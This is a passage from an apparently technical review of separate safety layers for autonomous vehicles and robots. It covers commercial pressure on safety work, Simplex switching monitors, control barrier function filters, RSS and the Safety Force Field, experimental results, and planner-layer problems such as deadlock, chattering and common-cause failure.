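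These studies give reasonable evidence that the gaps exist, but they can't show how much of the delay the gaps cause, because the samples are small and the participants volunteered or came through the researchers' contacts.

### Commercial pressure

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also says Figure fired him in September, days after he warned executives about the danger.

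Gruendel alleges that he gradually lost influence as his weekly safety meetings with the chief executive became fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly, Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. He claims that the company removed a safety feature from its Figure 02 robot because the chief engineer disliked how it looked. He estimated from his own impact tests that the robot could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

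According to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), the engineer also alleges that he presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, that the plan helped secure their investment, and that Figure "gutted" the plan in the same month the funding round closed. The round valued Figure at $39 billion.

Figure denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling or settlement, so the allegations remain unproven.

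If Gruendel's account is accurate, Figure had a safety plan and then cut it back, so commercial pressure can undo early safety work as well as delay it. He also says the plan helped win over investors, which would suggest that they don't care only about speed.

Survey evidence gives little support to the idea that developers delay safety work simply to save money. Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 safety practitioners, in part to test whether people in many fields see safety more as a cost than as a saving. They found no evidence in their data that safety is typically a cost-benefit question. But they recruited respondents through safety-related online channels and their own contacts, so the sample probably includes few of the executives who set budgets and launch dates. Respondents also worked in many industries, so the results may not apply to a start-up racing to sell its first robots.

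The NTSB's criticism of Uber's safety culture is stronger evidence than a lawsuit that has not gone to trial, because it came from an independent investigation. But a poor safety culture can have causes other than commercial pressure.

Software updates may weaken the incentive to finish safety work before release. Sifakis and Harel note that developers can change an autonomous vehicle's critical software over the air, which departs from standard engineering practice. A company that can update its whole fleet as quickly as Waymo did after the school-bus incidents has less to gain from finding a fault before launch, but people near vehicles running the first version still bear the risk.

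### When it makes sense to wait

Some safety work has to come late because nobody knows about the hazard until a prototype encounters it. Le Goues and colleagues say that simulators only approximate the physical world, which helps explain why developers still find faults in the field after extensive simulation. They describe field testing as the gold standard for robotics. Sifakis and Harel note that modern software teams develop the code and the design together as requirements change. A team that tried to complete its hazard analysis before building anything would be analysing a design it was likely to change.

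Developers still need these tests after careful early work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a project on robotic grasping for removing space debris. The project's engineers formalised their requirements and used mathematical proofs, but they also monitored the system at runtime, deliberately injected faults and ran physical tests.

Waiting makes sense when the hazard is unknown, the prototype can do little harm while the team looks for it, and the team can still change the design. A light robot moving at walking pace inside a fenced test site may meet all three conditions. Sifakis and Harel point out that a vehicle confined to a limited area has far fewer kinds of interaction and a more predictable environment, so the team has fewer surprises to prepare for.

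Uber's testing in Tempe did not meet the first two conditions. People crossing away from a crosswalk are a familiar hazard, and the car was travelling at 45 mph on a public road. Figure's robots may have a similar problem if Gruendel's measurements are right. Engineers can estimate how hard an arm will hit from its mass, speed and stiffness, so they can know before the robot is finished that a strong, fast arm can injure someone. Tests may still show a higher force than expected, but a limit on force belongs in the first set of requirements.

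The argument also weakens as a prototype turns into a product. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure forecasts more than 200,000 of its robots will be at work in factories and homes by 2029. Correcting a weakness in the arm's design would be far more expensive on that many robots than on a handful of prototypes, and a software update wouldn't be enough if the motor had to be replaced.

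Even when a hazard is unknown, a team can prepare the design for what its tests may reveal. In the wet-road example, the team could not have known the braking rate of 4 m/s² before it tested the car, but it could have known that braking varies with the road surface and given the waypoint a field for the rate. After the test, the team would then have changed a number in the planner and controller instead of adding a monitor that the planner doesn't account for.

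*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers across robotics consider the values that matter in deployment, including safety, from the design stage onward and keep revising their view of future risks. Sifakis and Harel also want teams to catch design errors as early as possible, even though the requirements will change. They say no one has yet found a rigorous development method that allows for both.

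## How does a separate safety layer work?

A separate safety layer checks many times a second whether the nominal controller's next command is safe, and decides what to send to the brakes or motors if it isn't. The layer can use the same mathematics whether a team adds it a month before launch or plans it from the start. Engineers mostly use one of two designs. A switching layer hands control to a backup controller while the backup can still avoid the hazard. A safety filter leaves the nominal controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as safety requires.

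### Switching to a backup controller

The best-known switching design is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s to upgrade control software safely while a system was running. It has a nominal controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup controller, a monitor that tracks the vehicle's state, and a rule for choosing which controller's commands reach the actuators. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare it to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

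The hard part is working out how long that is. In the braking example, a vehicle at 10 m/s with brakes that deliver 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. A monitor that switched at exactly 10 m would work only if it checked the distance continuously, and real monitors check at intervals. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the nominal controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Before the next check, the vehicle could travel 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it would need another 10.4 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 11.4 m.

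For a period *T* and a greatest possible acceleration *b*, the nominal controller may keep control only if

*d* ≥ *vT* + *bT*²/2 + (*v* + *bT*)²/(2*a*).

This rule assumes the worst command the nominal controller could issue. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a less cautious version, in which each command passes through the monitor before it reaches the actuators. The monitor calculates where that command would take the vehicle by the next check and blocks it only if the resulting state is outside the recoverable set. A vehicle holding a steady 10 m/s could then continue until it was 11 m from the obstacle.

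For a car approaching a wall, the monitor can use a formula to test whether a state is recoverable. For a more complicated system, it can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state. It accepts the nominal command if the simulated vehicle avoids the obstacle and ends somewhere it can safely remain, such as at rest on the shoulder. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its simulated manoeuvre might end in a circle it can keep flying.

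With simulation, engineers don't have to calculate the whole recoverable set in advance. Simulation is also easier to adapt. If the road is wet, engineers can change the braking rate in the simulation, whereas they would have to recalculate a stored set. But a long simulated manoeuvre is more sensitive to sensor noise and model errors.

In F-16 fighter jets, the pilot is the nominal controller and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is the switching layer. The system repeatedly predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. It compares this path, plus a safety buffer, with a terrain map and takes over when the two would meet. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the aircraft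 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers of that system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, engineers tested when a pull-up would count as a nuisance by having pilots fly towards the ground and begin an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided the system should start its manoeuvre with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

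A backup is more useful if it can work when other parts of the vehicle have failed. Collaborative cruise control relies on radio messages between vehicles, so it loses information when the connection drops. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) proposes a backup controller that follows the car ahead using only the lidar distance and the follower's own speed. In simulation, this controller avoided collisions during emergency braking without radio messages.

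The backup controller also needs time to start, because it runs on its own schedule and may not issue a command immediately. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), the monitor therefore looks two periods ahead. The first period covers the time until the monitor's next check, and the second gives the backup time to start. With two periods of 0.1 seconds, the switching point in the braking example moves from 11.4 m to 12.9 m.

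The design also needs a rule for when to give control back to the nominal controller. If the monitor returned control as soon as the vehicle was just inside the recoverable set, the two controllers could alternate many times a second, wearing out the actuators and jolting any passengers. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. SOTER's monitor waits until the robot would remain safe for two more periods whatever the nominal controller did.

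Desai and colleagues also use the framework to stop a drone from running out of battery. The monitor calculates how much charge would remain if the drone used power at the highest possible rate for two more periods. If that would be too low for a landing, the backup lands the drone. The nominal controller regains control only when the charge exceeds 85%, so the drone doesn't take off again after a few seconds on the charger.

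### Filtering the command

A safety filter can intervene more gently because it can ask for a little braking early on. Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from the edge of the recoverable set. In the braking example, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

*h* is the distance that would remain between the vehicle and the obstacle after an emergency stop. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, *h* is 5 m. When *h* reaches zero, the vehicle can only just stop in time.

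The control barrier condition limits how quickly this margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The engineer chooses the positive constant *α*, which has units of 1/s. If *α* is 0.5, a margin of 20 m may shrink at up to 10 m/s, a margin of 5 m at up to 2.5 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all.

To turn this into a limit on acceleration *u*, the engineer works out how *h* changes as the vehicle moves. The distance *d* falls at rate *v*, and the speed changes at rate *u*, so

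d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*.

Putting this into the control barrier condition and rearranging gives

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1).

At 30 m from the obstacle, *h* is 20 m and the limit is 5 × (0.5 × 20/10 − 1) = 0, so the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 15 m the limit is −3.75 m/s², so the vehicle must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. The table compares this filter with one that uses *α* = 2 and with the switching monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds. In each row the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s.

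| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Switching monitor | Filter limit, *α* = 0.5 | Filter limit, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | No change | 0 m/s² | No effect |
| 20 m | 10 m | No change | −2.5 m/s² | No effect |
| 15 m | 5 m | No change | −3.75 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | No change | −4.5 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 11 m | 1 m | Full braking | −4.75 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | Full braking | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

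A small *α* makes the filter intervene early, which slows the task. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, reports this delay for a robot arm passing an obstacle. As he raised a parameter with a role similar to *α* from 250 to 1,500, the time for that part of the task fell from 10.07 to 6.86 seconds. With no filter, the arm took 5.79 seconds.

A large *α* can be unsafe if the filter updates too slowly, because the condition assumes that the command can change continuously. With *α* = 20, a filter would let the vehicle travel at 10 m/s when the margin was 0.5 m. If the next update came 0.1 seconds later, the vehicle would have travelled 1 m and could no longer stop in time.

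In the braking example, the filter compares the requested acceleration with the limit and outputs the lower of the two. At 15 m, with *α* set to 0.5, the limit is −3.75 m/s². If the planner requests 1 m/s², the filter changes the command to −3.75 m/s², but it leaves a request for −4 m/s² unchanged.

Most robots have several commands to coordinate, such as steering and braking. Suppose the state *x* (positions, speeds and so on) changes according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is now a list of commands. At each step, the filter solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly:

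minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₙ‖², subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*).

Here *u*ₙ is the nominal command, and ∇*h* describes how *h* changes with each part of the state. The program finds the permitted command closest to the nominal one, within the actuators' limits. Each further obstacle adds an inequality.

*h* must be chosen so that the inequality contains *u*, or the filter will have nothing to adjust. The distance *d* alone would not work, because it falls at rate *v* whatever the acceleration is at that instant. There must also always be a command that satisfies the inequality. In the braking example, full braking satisfies it by keeping *h* constant. With several obstacles, the program may have no solution, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recommends having a backup controller ready even when the main design is a filter.

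A filter also depends on an accurate model. On a wet road, where the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop, a filter that assumed dry-road braking would calculate a margin of 2.5 m at that distance when the real margin was zero. Singletary says control barrier functions are less common on real machines because they need a very accurate model and can be difficult to set up properly. His thesis develops versions that need less knowledge of the machine. He applied one to a robot arm that fries fast food. During the movements he reports, the arm is never more than 11 cm from the frame around it, so a filter with a large safety buffer would leave it unable to work.

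Other safety layers use reachability analysis. A filter based on the Hamilton–Jacobi method needs to act only at the edge of the recoverable set, but engineers usually have to calculate that set before the robot starts moving. Musau and colleagues used a faster, rougher method on a one-tenth-scale model race car. Every 0.05 seconds, their software used the nominal command to calculate boxes containing all the positions the car could reach in the next second, allowing for errors in the sensors and the model. If a box overlapped an obstacle or another car's predicted position, the layer switched to a backup.

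The boxes cover uncertainty that a single simulated path would miss, but they also include places the car couldn't reach. So when the software found an overlap, it repeated the calculation with smaller time steps to check whether the danger was real. The whole check had to finish within 25 milliseconds.

### Rules for driving near other vehicles

On a road, the obstacle is often another car, so the safety layer has to assume something about what that car will do. Assuming the worst is impractical, because a car that had to allow for every nearby driver closing in from all sides could never travel at speed on a busy motorway. Two published rules try to define which actions by other road users a car must be prepared for.

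Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

*d*ₘᵢₙ = *vᵣρ* + *bρ*²/2 + (*vᵣ* + *bρ*)²/(2*a*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*a*₂).

The rear car travels at *vᵣ* and may accelerate at up to *b* during its response time *ρ*, then brakes at *a*₁ or more. The front car travels at *v*₂ and brakes at no more than *a*₂. If the calculated gap is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

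Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, *b* is 2 m/s², *a*₁ is 5 m/s² and *a*₂ is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 5.25 m while responding and another 12.1 m while braking. The front car covers 6.25 m before it stops, so the minimum gap is 11.1 m. If the front car is stationary and the response time is 0.1 seconds, the formula gives 11.4 m, the same as the switching distance in the braking example.

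When the gap is too short, the rear car must brake once its response time is over. RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous under RSS only when both distances are too short.

The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If engineers assumed that the front car could brake at no more than 5 m/s², the gap would fall to about 7.4 m. A car following at that distance could obey the rule as configured and still hit a front car that braked at 8 m/s².

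NVIDIA, whose chips and software many self-driving developers use, published its own rule two years later. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a layer in motion planning that works with any driving software. The layer gives each road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while following the lane or holding its current steering. It works out where the car could be at each moment if it braked at least that firmly, up to its physical limit. Nistér and colleagues call this region of space and time the car's claimed set.

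The main requirement is that road users start their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap. If two cars are driving towards each other at 10 m/s and each needs 10 m to stop, both must act by the time they are 20 m apart. When one car follows another, only the rear car has to brake, because braking by the front car would make the overlap worse. The proof that the rule prevents collisions relies on the fact that a claimed set does not grow while its road user carries out the safety procedure. If everyone starts in time, the sets never overlap, so the vehicles never collide.

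With the braking rates from the RSS example, the Safety Force Field gives a minimum following distance of 3.75 m before any allowance for delay. The RSS distance of 11.1 m is longer only because it includes the response time. Under the NVIDIA rule, each road user must allow for its own delay, so using 3.75 m as the whole following distance would be a serious mistake.

The two rules also differ when cars merge. In slow, dense traffic, a car may have to edge diagonally into a lane before it is fully ahead of the car it is merging in front of. Nistér and colleagues object that rules like RSS, which consider lengthwise and sideways distances separately and require at least one to be adequate, would prohibit this. The Safety Force Field can allow it because it checks both directions together.

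The NVIDIA rule can also use different safety procedures for different road users. For a pedestrian who isn't paying attention, the procedure can be to run in any direction as fast as they can, so the car has to leave room for all those paths. At blind corners, the layer allows for the possibility that someone is coming. But both depend on the car's perception. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a layer that relied on its classifications could have given her the wrong claimed set.

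Both rules are meant to keep the car from causing a collision, provided that its measurements and the assumptions about braking are correct. They can't guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car stopped in a queue can obey both rules and still be hit from behind.

### The case for keeping the layer separate

The main advantage of a separate layer is that engineers may be able to prove it safe even when they can't prove the nominal controller safe. In the braking example, the proof takes only a few lines. At each check, the monitor leaves the nominal controller in charge only if *h* will be at least zero at the next check. Otherwise it applies full braking, which keeps *h* constant. Because no command brakes harder than *a*, *h* can't rise while the vehicle moves forward, so if it is at least zero at the end of a period, it was at least zero throughout. A vehicle that starts with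 *h* at or above zero therefore never hits the obstacle.

This proof relies on only one property of the nominal controller, its maximum acceleration. The controller could be a neural network with a billion parameters or a person with a joystick, and the proof would not get any longer. This is why engineers are also interested in using separate layers to guard end-to-end models.

Testing can't easily provide the same assurance. In commercial aviation, developers have to address any dangerous failure likely to occur more than once in a billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less often than that, they would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure. They would have to repeat the testing for each new version of the controller, because it could behave differently. With a separate layer, they can update the nominal controller without repeating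 the layer's proof. They can also test experimental controllers on real hardware with less risk.

Proofs are also possible for realistic driving rules. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) wrote a mathematical model of RSS that combines the cars' continuous motion with their controllers' decisions. The model permits any acceleration that satisfies the rule and leaves the choice to the controller. Using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, they showed that cars following the rule do not collide along the direction of travel. This proof does not cover sideways motion. They then proved that more specific controllers stay within the permitted choices, and compiled those controllers into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

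Genin, Dietrich and colleagues (2023) give another reason for separation in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*. Their nominal planner weighs distance from obstacles against progress, so it can give up much of its safety margin, and measurement noise may then be enough to cause a collision. Their backup controller does not make that trade-off. It leaves the planner in control until only a limited set of actions can still guarantee that the vehicle can avoid a collision, and then takes over.

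The proof still holds after a planner update only if the new software stays within the assumed limits. If a new planner could accelerate at 3 m/s², for example, the switching point in the braking example would have to move from 11.4 m to 11.6 m. Verifying the layer also does not show whether the perception data are right, or whether the planner and the layer work well together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recommends using these layers to add to developers' confidence in a nominal controller, and warns against treating them as a substitute for it.

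The layer must stay simple enough to check. Supporters of Simplex favour simple switching rules and backup manoeuvres that engineers plan in advance. The standards organisation ASTM has published a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, which gives developers a possible way to certify controllers that they can't verify by traditional means.

### What tests have measured

Genin and colleagues tested their verified backup controller in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle. They adapted the controller from earlier work on collision avoidance for aircraft, and it allows for uncertainty in how the vehicle and moving obstacles will behave. In deliberately difficult simulations, it significantly reduced collisions. The tests on the small vehicle showed that the design could run on real hardware, but not how well it would work on a full-size car in traffic.

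A stronger test of separation is to pair the layer with a bad planner. The magazine Inverse described a layer that checks each planned trajectory against everything other road users could do within the traffic rules, and supplies a safe alternative when necessary. Its developers tested it on dangerous urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that took no account of other road users. Because the traffic was recorded, the test couldn't show how other road users would react to the car's manoeuvres.

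Musau and colleagues measured collisions with and without a safety layer for three controllers on their simulated race car. One followed a fixed path, one used a neural network to steer from camera images, and one headed for the widest gap. The table gives the percentage of runs with collisions on a track with obstacles and two opponents.

| Controller | Speed | Without layer | With layer |
|---|---|---|---|
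| Path follower | 0.5 m/s | 100% | 0% |
| Path follower | 1.0 m/s | 100% | 0% |
| Path follower | 1.5 m/s | 40% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0.5 m/s | 20% | 20% |
| Neural network | 1.0 m/s | 100% | 40% |
| Neural network | 1.5 m/s | 100% | 80% |
| Gap follower | 0.5 m/s | 0% | 100% |
| Gap follower | 1.0 m/s | 0% | 0% |
| Gap follower | 1.5 m/s | 60% | 0% |

The layer helped in most of these cases, but it made the gap follower much worse at 0.5 m/s. Each percentage comes from only five one-minute runs, so small differences mean little, but a change from no collisions to collisions in all five runs is hard to dismiss as chance. The backup was a slower, more cautious version of the gap follower, and Musau and colleagues had not verified it. The results show that a layer with an unverified backup can cause collisions that the nominal controller would have avoided. They don't contradict the theory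 behind Simplex, which requires a backup that keeps the vehicle safe.

In later experiments, they eliminated all the collisions by making the software look further ahead, but the backup controller then took over much more often. The small computer on the physical car could run the calculations fast enough. At the two speeds they timed, with the 25-millisecond limit, it missed no more than 0.03% of its deadlines on average.

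Desai and colleagues measured how much safety switching slows a drone. On a course with four waypoints, the nominal controller took 10 seconds on average but could hit obstacles. The backup controller alone took 24 seconds. With SOTER switching between them, the drone took 14 seconds.

SOTER's tests included real drones, but the largest was 104 hours of simulated flight over about 1,500 km. The nominal controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. Backup controllers took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. There was no comparison flight without the safety layer, so these figures can't show how many crashes SOTER prevented. The conditions were also easier than those outdoors, because there was no wind, the obstacles didn't move, and the software had a map of all of them.

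In all 34 crashes, the monitor correctly triggered a switch to the backup controller, but the computer did not run that controller in time. SOTER's safety proof assumes that the backup runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating system used in the simulation did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is built to run programs by fixed deadlines, would prevent these crashes, but they left testing this for future work.

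## What goes wrong between the planner and a separate safety layer?

A safety layer can do what its proof requires and still leave a vehicle stuck, jerking or braking unnecessarily. This often happens because developers built the planner as if its commands would always reach the brakes and motors unchanged. When the layer alters a command, the planner usually receives no data on the reason, so it may issue the same command again.

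### Deadlock

Suppose a delivery robot that can move in any direction has to reach a door on the far side of a parked van. Its planner always commands motion straight towards the door. At the van, the safety filter removes the part of the command that points into the van and passes on the rest, so the robot slides along the van's side. When the robot is directly opposite the door, the whole command points into the van, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. The planner keeps issuing the same command, so the robot never reaches the door.

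Engineers call this a deadlock. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out where it can happen when the nominal controller would always reach its goal without a filter. In the notation of the quadratic program, a state *x* away from the goal is a stuck point if

*h*(*x*) = 0 and *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*ₙ = −*λg*(*x*)*g*(*x*)ᵀ∇*h*(*x*) for some *λ* > 0.

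The first condition puts the robot at the edge of the set the filter protects. The second means the nominal command would move it out of the set in exactly the direction that the filter's correction cancels. Mestres and colleagues proved that the stuck points do not depend on which valid barrier function the engineer picks or on *α*, so making the filter more or less cautious will not remove them.

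Some stuck points are harder to escape than others. At a round pillar, the robot stops only if it arrives exactly in line with its goal, and a slight push sideways sends it round. At the flat side of the van, a push doesn't help because the robot slides back to where it was stuck. Mestres and colleagues also found that filters can make a vehicle circle forever or drift ever further away. They showed that tuning the filter can prevent the drifting under mild conditions, and can prevent the circling in systems with two state variables.

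*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) proposes a rule for robots that block each other. If two robots keep similar headings for one second, the rule replaces their goal-seeking commands with commands to turn away from each other for the next second. These commands still pass through the safety filter. The rule covers only this kind of deadlock, so the robot behind the van needs a planner that accounts for the van when choosing a route.

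### Chattering

A conflict between the planner and the safety layer can also make the vehicle oscillate instead of stopping. In this problem, called chattering, the controller repeatedly commands a move across a limit, and the filter blocks it each time. A filter can disrupt a controller that was trained without one. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a neural network to fly a small Crazyflie drone along a path, then added a filter for the flight, and the drone followed the path poorly. A network trained with the filter flew more smoothly and tracked the path better.

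One measure of chattering is how quickly the command changes from one step to the next. If a car's command alternated between accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s² every 0.1 seconds, it would change at 70 m/s³. Uber's test car in Tempe had a limit of 5 m/s³. Real brakes could not follow such a command, so the car's motion would differ from what the safety layer had calculated.

In a switching design, the usual remedy is to keep the backup in control until the vehicle has a comfortable margin, as SOTER does. For a learned controller, developers can include the filter in training.

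### No permitted command

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop, and an obstacle comes into view 9 m ahead. With *α* = 0.5, the filter requires braking at 5.25 m/s² or more, but the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking would still cut the impact speed to about 3.2 m/s, but the vehicle will brake fully only if its developers decided in advance what it should do when the solver fails.

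Constraints can also conflict even when the vehicle could satisfy each alone. At 15 m from the obstacle, the same filter requires braking at 3.75 m/s² or more. If a second constraint limits braking to 3 m/s² because a lorry is close behind, no command satisfies both. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives conditions under which a filter with several barrier functions always has a solution. A filter can have a solution at every step and still get stuck, so the paper also gives conditions for stuck points where unsafe regions overlap.

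Engineers often clamp a command to the range that the actuators can deliver, a step that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes. This makes the command executable, but it may no longer satisfy the safety condition, so a fallback is still necessary. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for a four-legged robot. The filter searches for an acceptable command for a fixed number of steps and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. They trained that fallback in simulation, so there is no proof that it is safe.

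### Corrections that are safe only for now

Some safety layers choose the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the constraints at the next time step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety at later steps. A predictive safety filter uses model predictive control to look further ahead, and it accepts only sequences of commands that end in states where the vehicle can remain safe. The vehicle then always has a safe sequence of commands available, as long as the model's error stays within the assumed limits, but the filter takes more computing time than simpler ones.

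Even this guarantee covers only safety. Suppose a car could avoid a stopped lorry by steering 2° to the left or 3° to the right. A filter that minimises the immediate correction would steer left. If the left lane is closed 40 m further on, the car can stop safely but may be unable to continue. A predictive filter may help by counting its corrections over several future steps, but it then has to estimate what the planner will request. The planner usually has the map and the route, so it is better placed to choose a side if it receives the constraint early enough.

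### False alarms

A monitor that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour. With one false alarm per million checks, it intervenes wrongly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have 360 false interventions a day, and each sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision.

Real emergencies may be much rarer than false alarms. If the monitor prevents one collision per 1,000 hours, the developers will see about 36 false alarms for every useful intervention. The false alarms spoil tests and annoy passengers every week, while the harm from a weaker monitor may not appear for months. The team therefore has a strong reason to make the monitor less sensitive or delay its response.

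Waiting for a second alarm prevents far fewer wrong interventions when false alarms persist than when they are independent. If they were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 3,200 years of continuous driving. But a cloud of steam or a reflection can easily last longer than the tenth of a second between checks. If half of all false alarms persist until the next check, the wait only reduces wrong interventions from one every 28 hours to one every 56. It also delays the response to every real emergency by 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels another metre. Uber added a one-second action suppression to its test car because of the same worry about false alarms, and at its speed in Tempe the car travelled about 20 m in that second.

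A better remedy is to give the monitor enough information to tell a harmless object from a dangerous one. The learned perception software often has that information, but a monitor that uses it may fail along with the planner.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose the planner's perception misses one obstacle in 10,000, and a separate detector misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in ten million encounters. If the safety layer reads the planner's list of objects instead of using a separate detector, it will miss every obstacle the list omits, even if it runs on its own computer. The combined rate then stays at one in 10,000. Engineers call a fault that defeats both the main system and its protection a common-cause failure.

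Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Synergistic Redundancy* that copies of the same program cannot protect against a fault in the algorithm, because every copy has that fault. They recommend using different methods for the same job, such as using both satellite positioning and an inertial sensor to estimate where a vehicle is.

One safety layer design checks only whether an obstacle exists. Many neural networks detect and classify an object together, so a classification error can make them miss the obstacle. A car can brake without first classifying the obstacle as a bicycle or a pedestrian. The safety layer therefore uses a conventional lidar algorithm with detection limits that engineers can calculate. It reports the faults it finds to the learned software, but contains only software that engineers can verify.

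### What a verified layer can safely use

*Synergistic Simplex*, from the same research group, relaxes that restriction. Bansal and colleagues drew the autonomy stack as a graph whose arrows show where a fault can spread from one program to another. They then asked which outputs of the learned software the verified obstacle detector could use without losing its protection if that software fails.

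| Relation to the learned obstacle detector | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program depends on the other | Lane detection | Safe to use, because a failure of the learned obstacle detector alone still cannot cause a collision |
| The program feeds the obstacle detector | Shared preprocessing | Not safe to use, because one fault could disable both detectors |
| The program uses the obstacle detector's output | Planner | Excluded, because it creates a loop that the proof does not cover |

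The verified layer can also safely send its constraints to the planner, because it checks the planner's new proposal before the car acts on it. The proof assumes that this check never approves an unsafe action.

Using lane detection in the verified layer makes a failure more likely when lane detection and the learned obstacle detector fail at the same time. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane fault reaches the planner, *f*₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault reaches the verified layer. When both faults occur, the chance of a failure is *f*₁ with the older design, Perception Simplex, which uses no learned information. It is *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the new design, which uses lane detection, and *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no safety layer. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ have illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance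 of a failure is 20% with Perception Simplex, 36% with the new design and 60% with no safety layer.

Bansal and colleagues regard this double failure as outside the guarantee of either design, so its frequency matters. The definition of independence doesn't determine that frequency, because it requires only that neither program depends on the other. In their test, a single network finds both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a fault early in the network could affect lane and obstacle detection at once.

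The guarantee also assumes that sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as in Tempe.

They tested the design in the CARLA simulator, on roads without traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in no runs with either Perception Simplex or the new design.

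In a later test, the obstacle was in the next lane, where the car could pass it safely. Without a safety layer, the car completed all ten runs. With Perception Simplex, which brakes for nearby obstacles in any lane, it completed only one. With the new design, which usually eased off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane and braked only for one in the car's own lane, it completed seven. Successful runs took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one. The difference between one and seven is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only one simple scene.

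This network could not accept constraints from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested that direction separately in another simulator, nuPlan. In 29 of 39 runs, the car avoided an emergency stop and finished its route. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the braking zone, so the benefit depends on how early the planner responds. The researchers have not yet tested both directions in one stack.

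### Training with the filter in place

Developers can also adapt the planner to the safety layer. In reinforcement learning, the planner learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. If every command passes through the safety layer during training, the planner learns from the motion that the layer allows.

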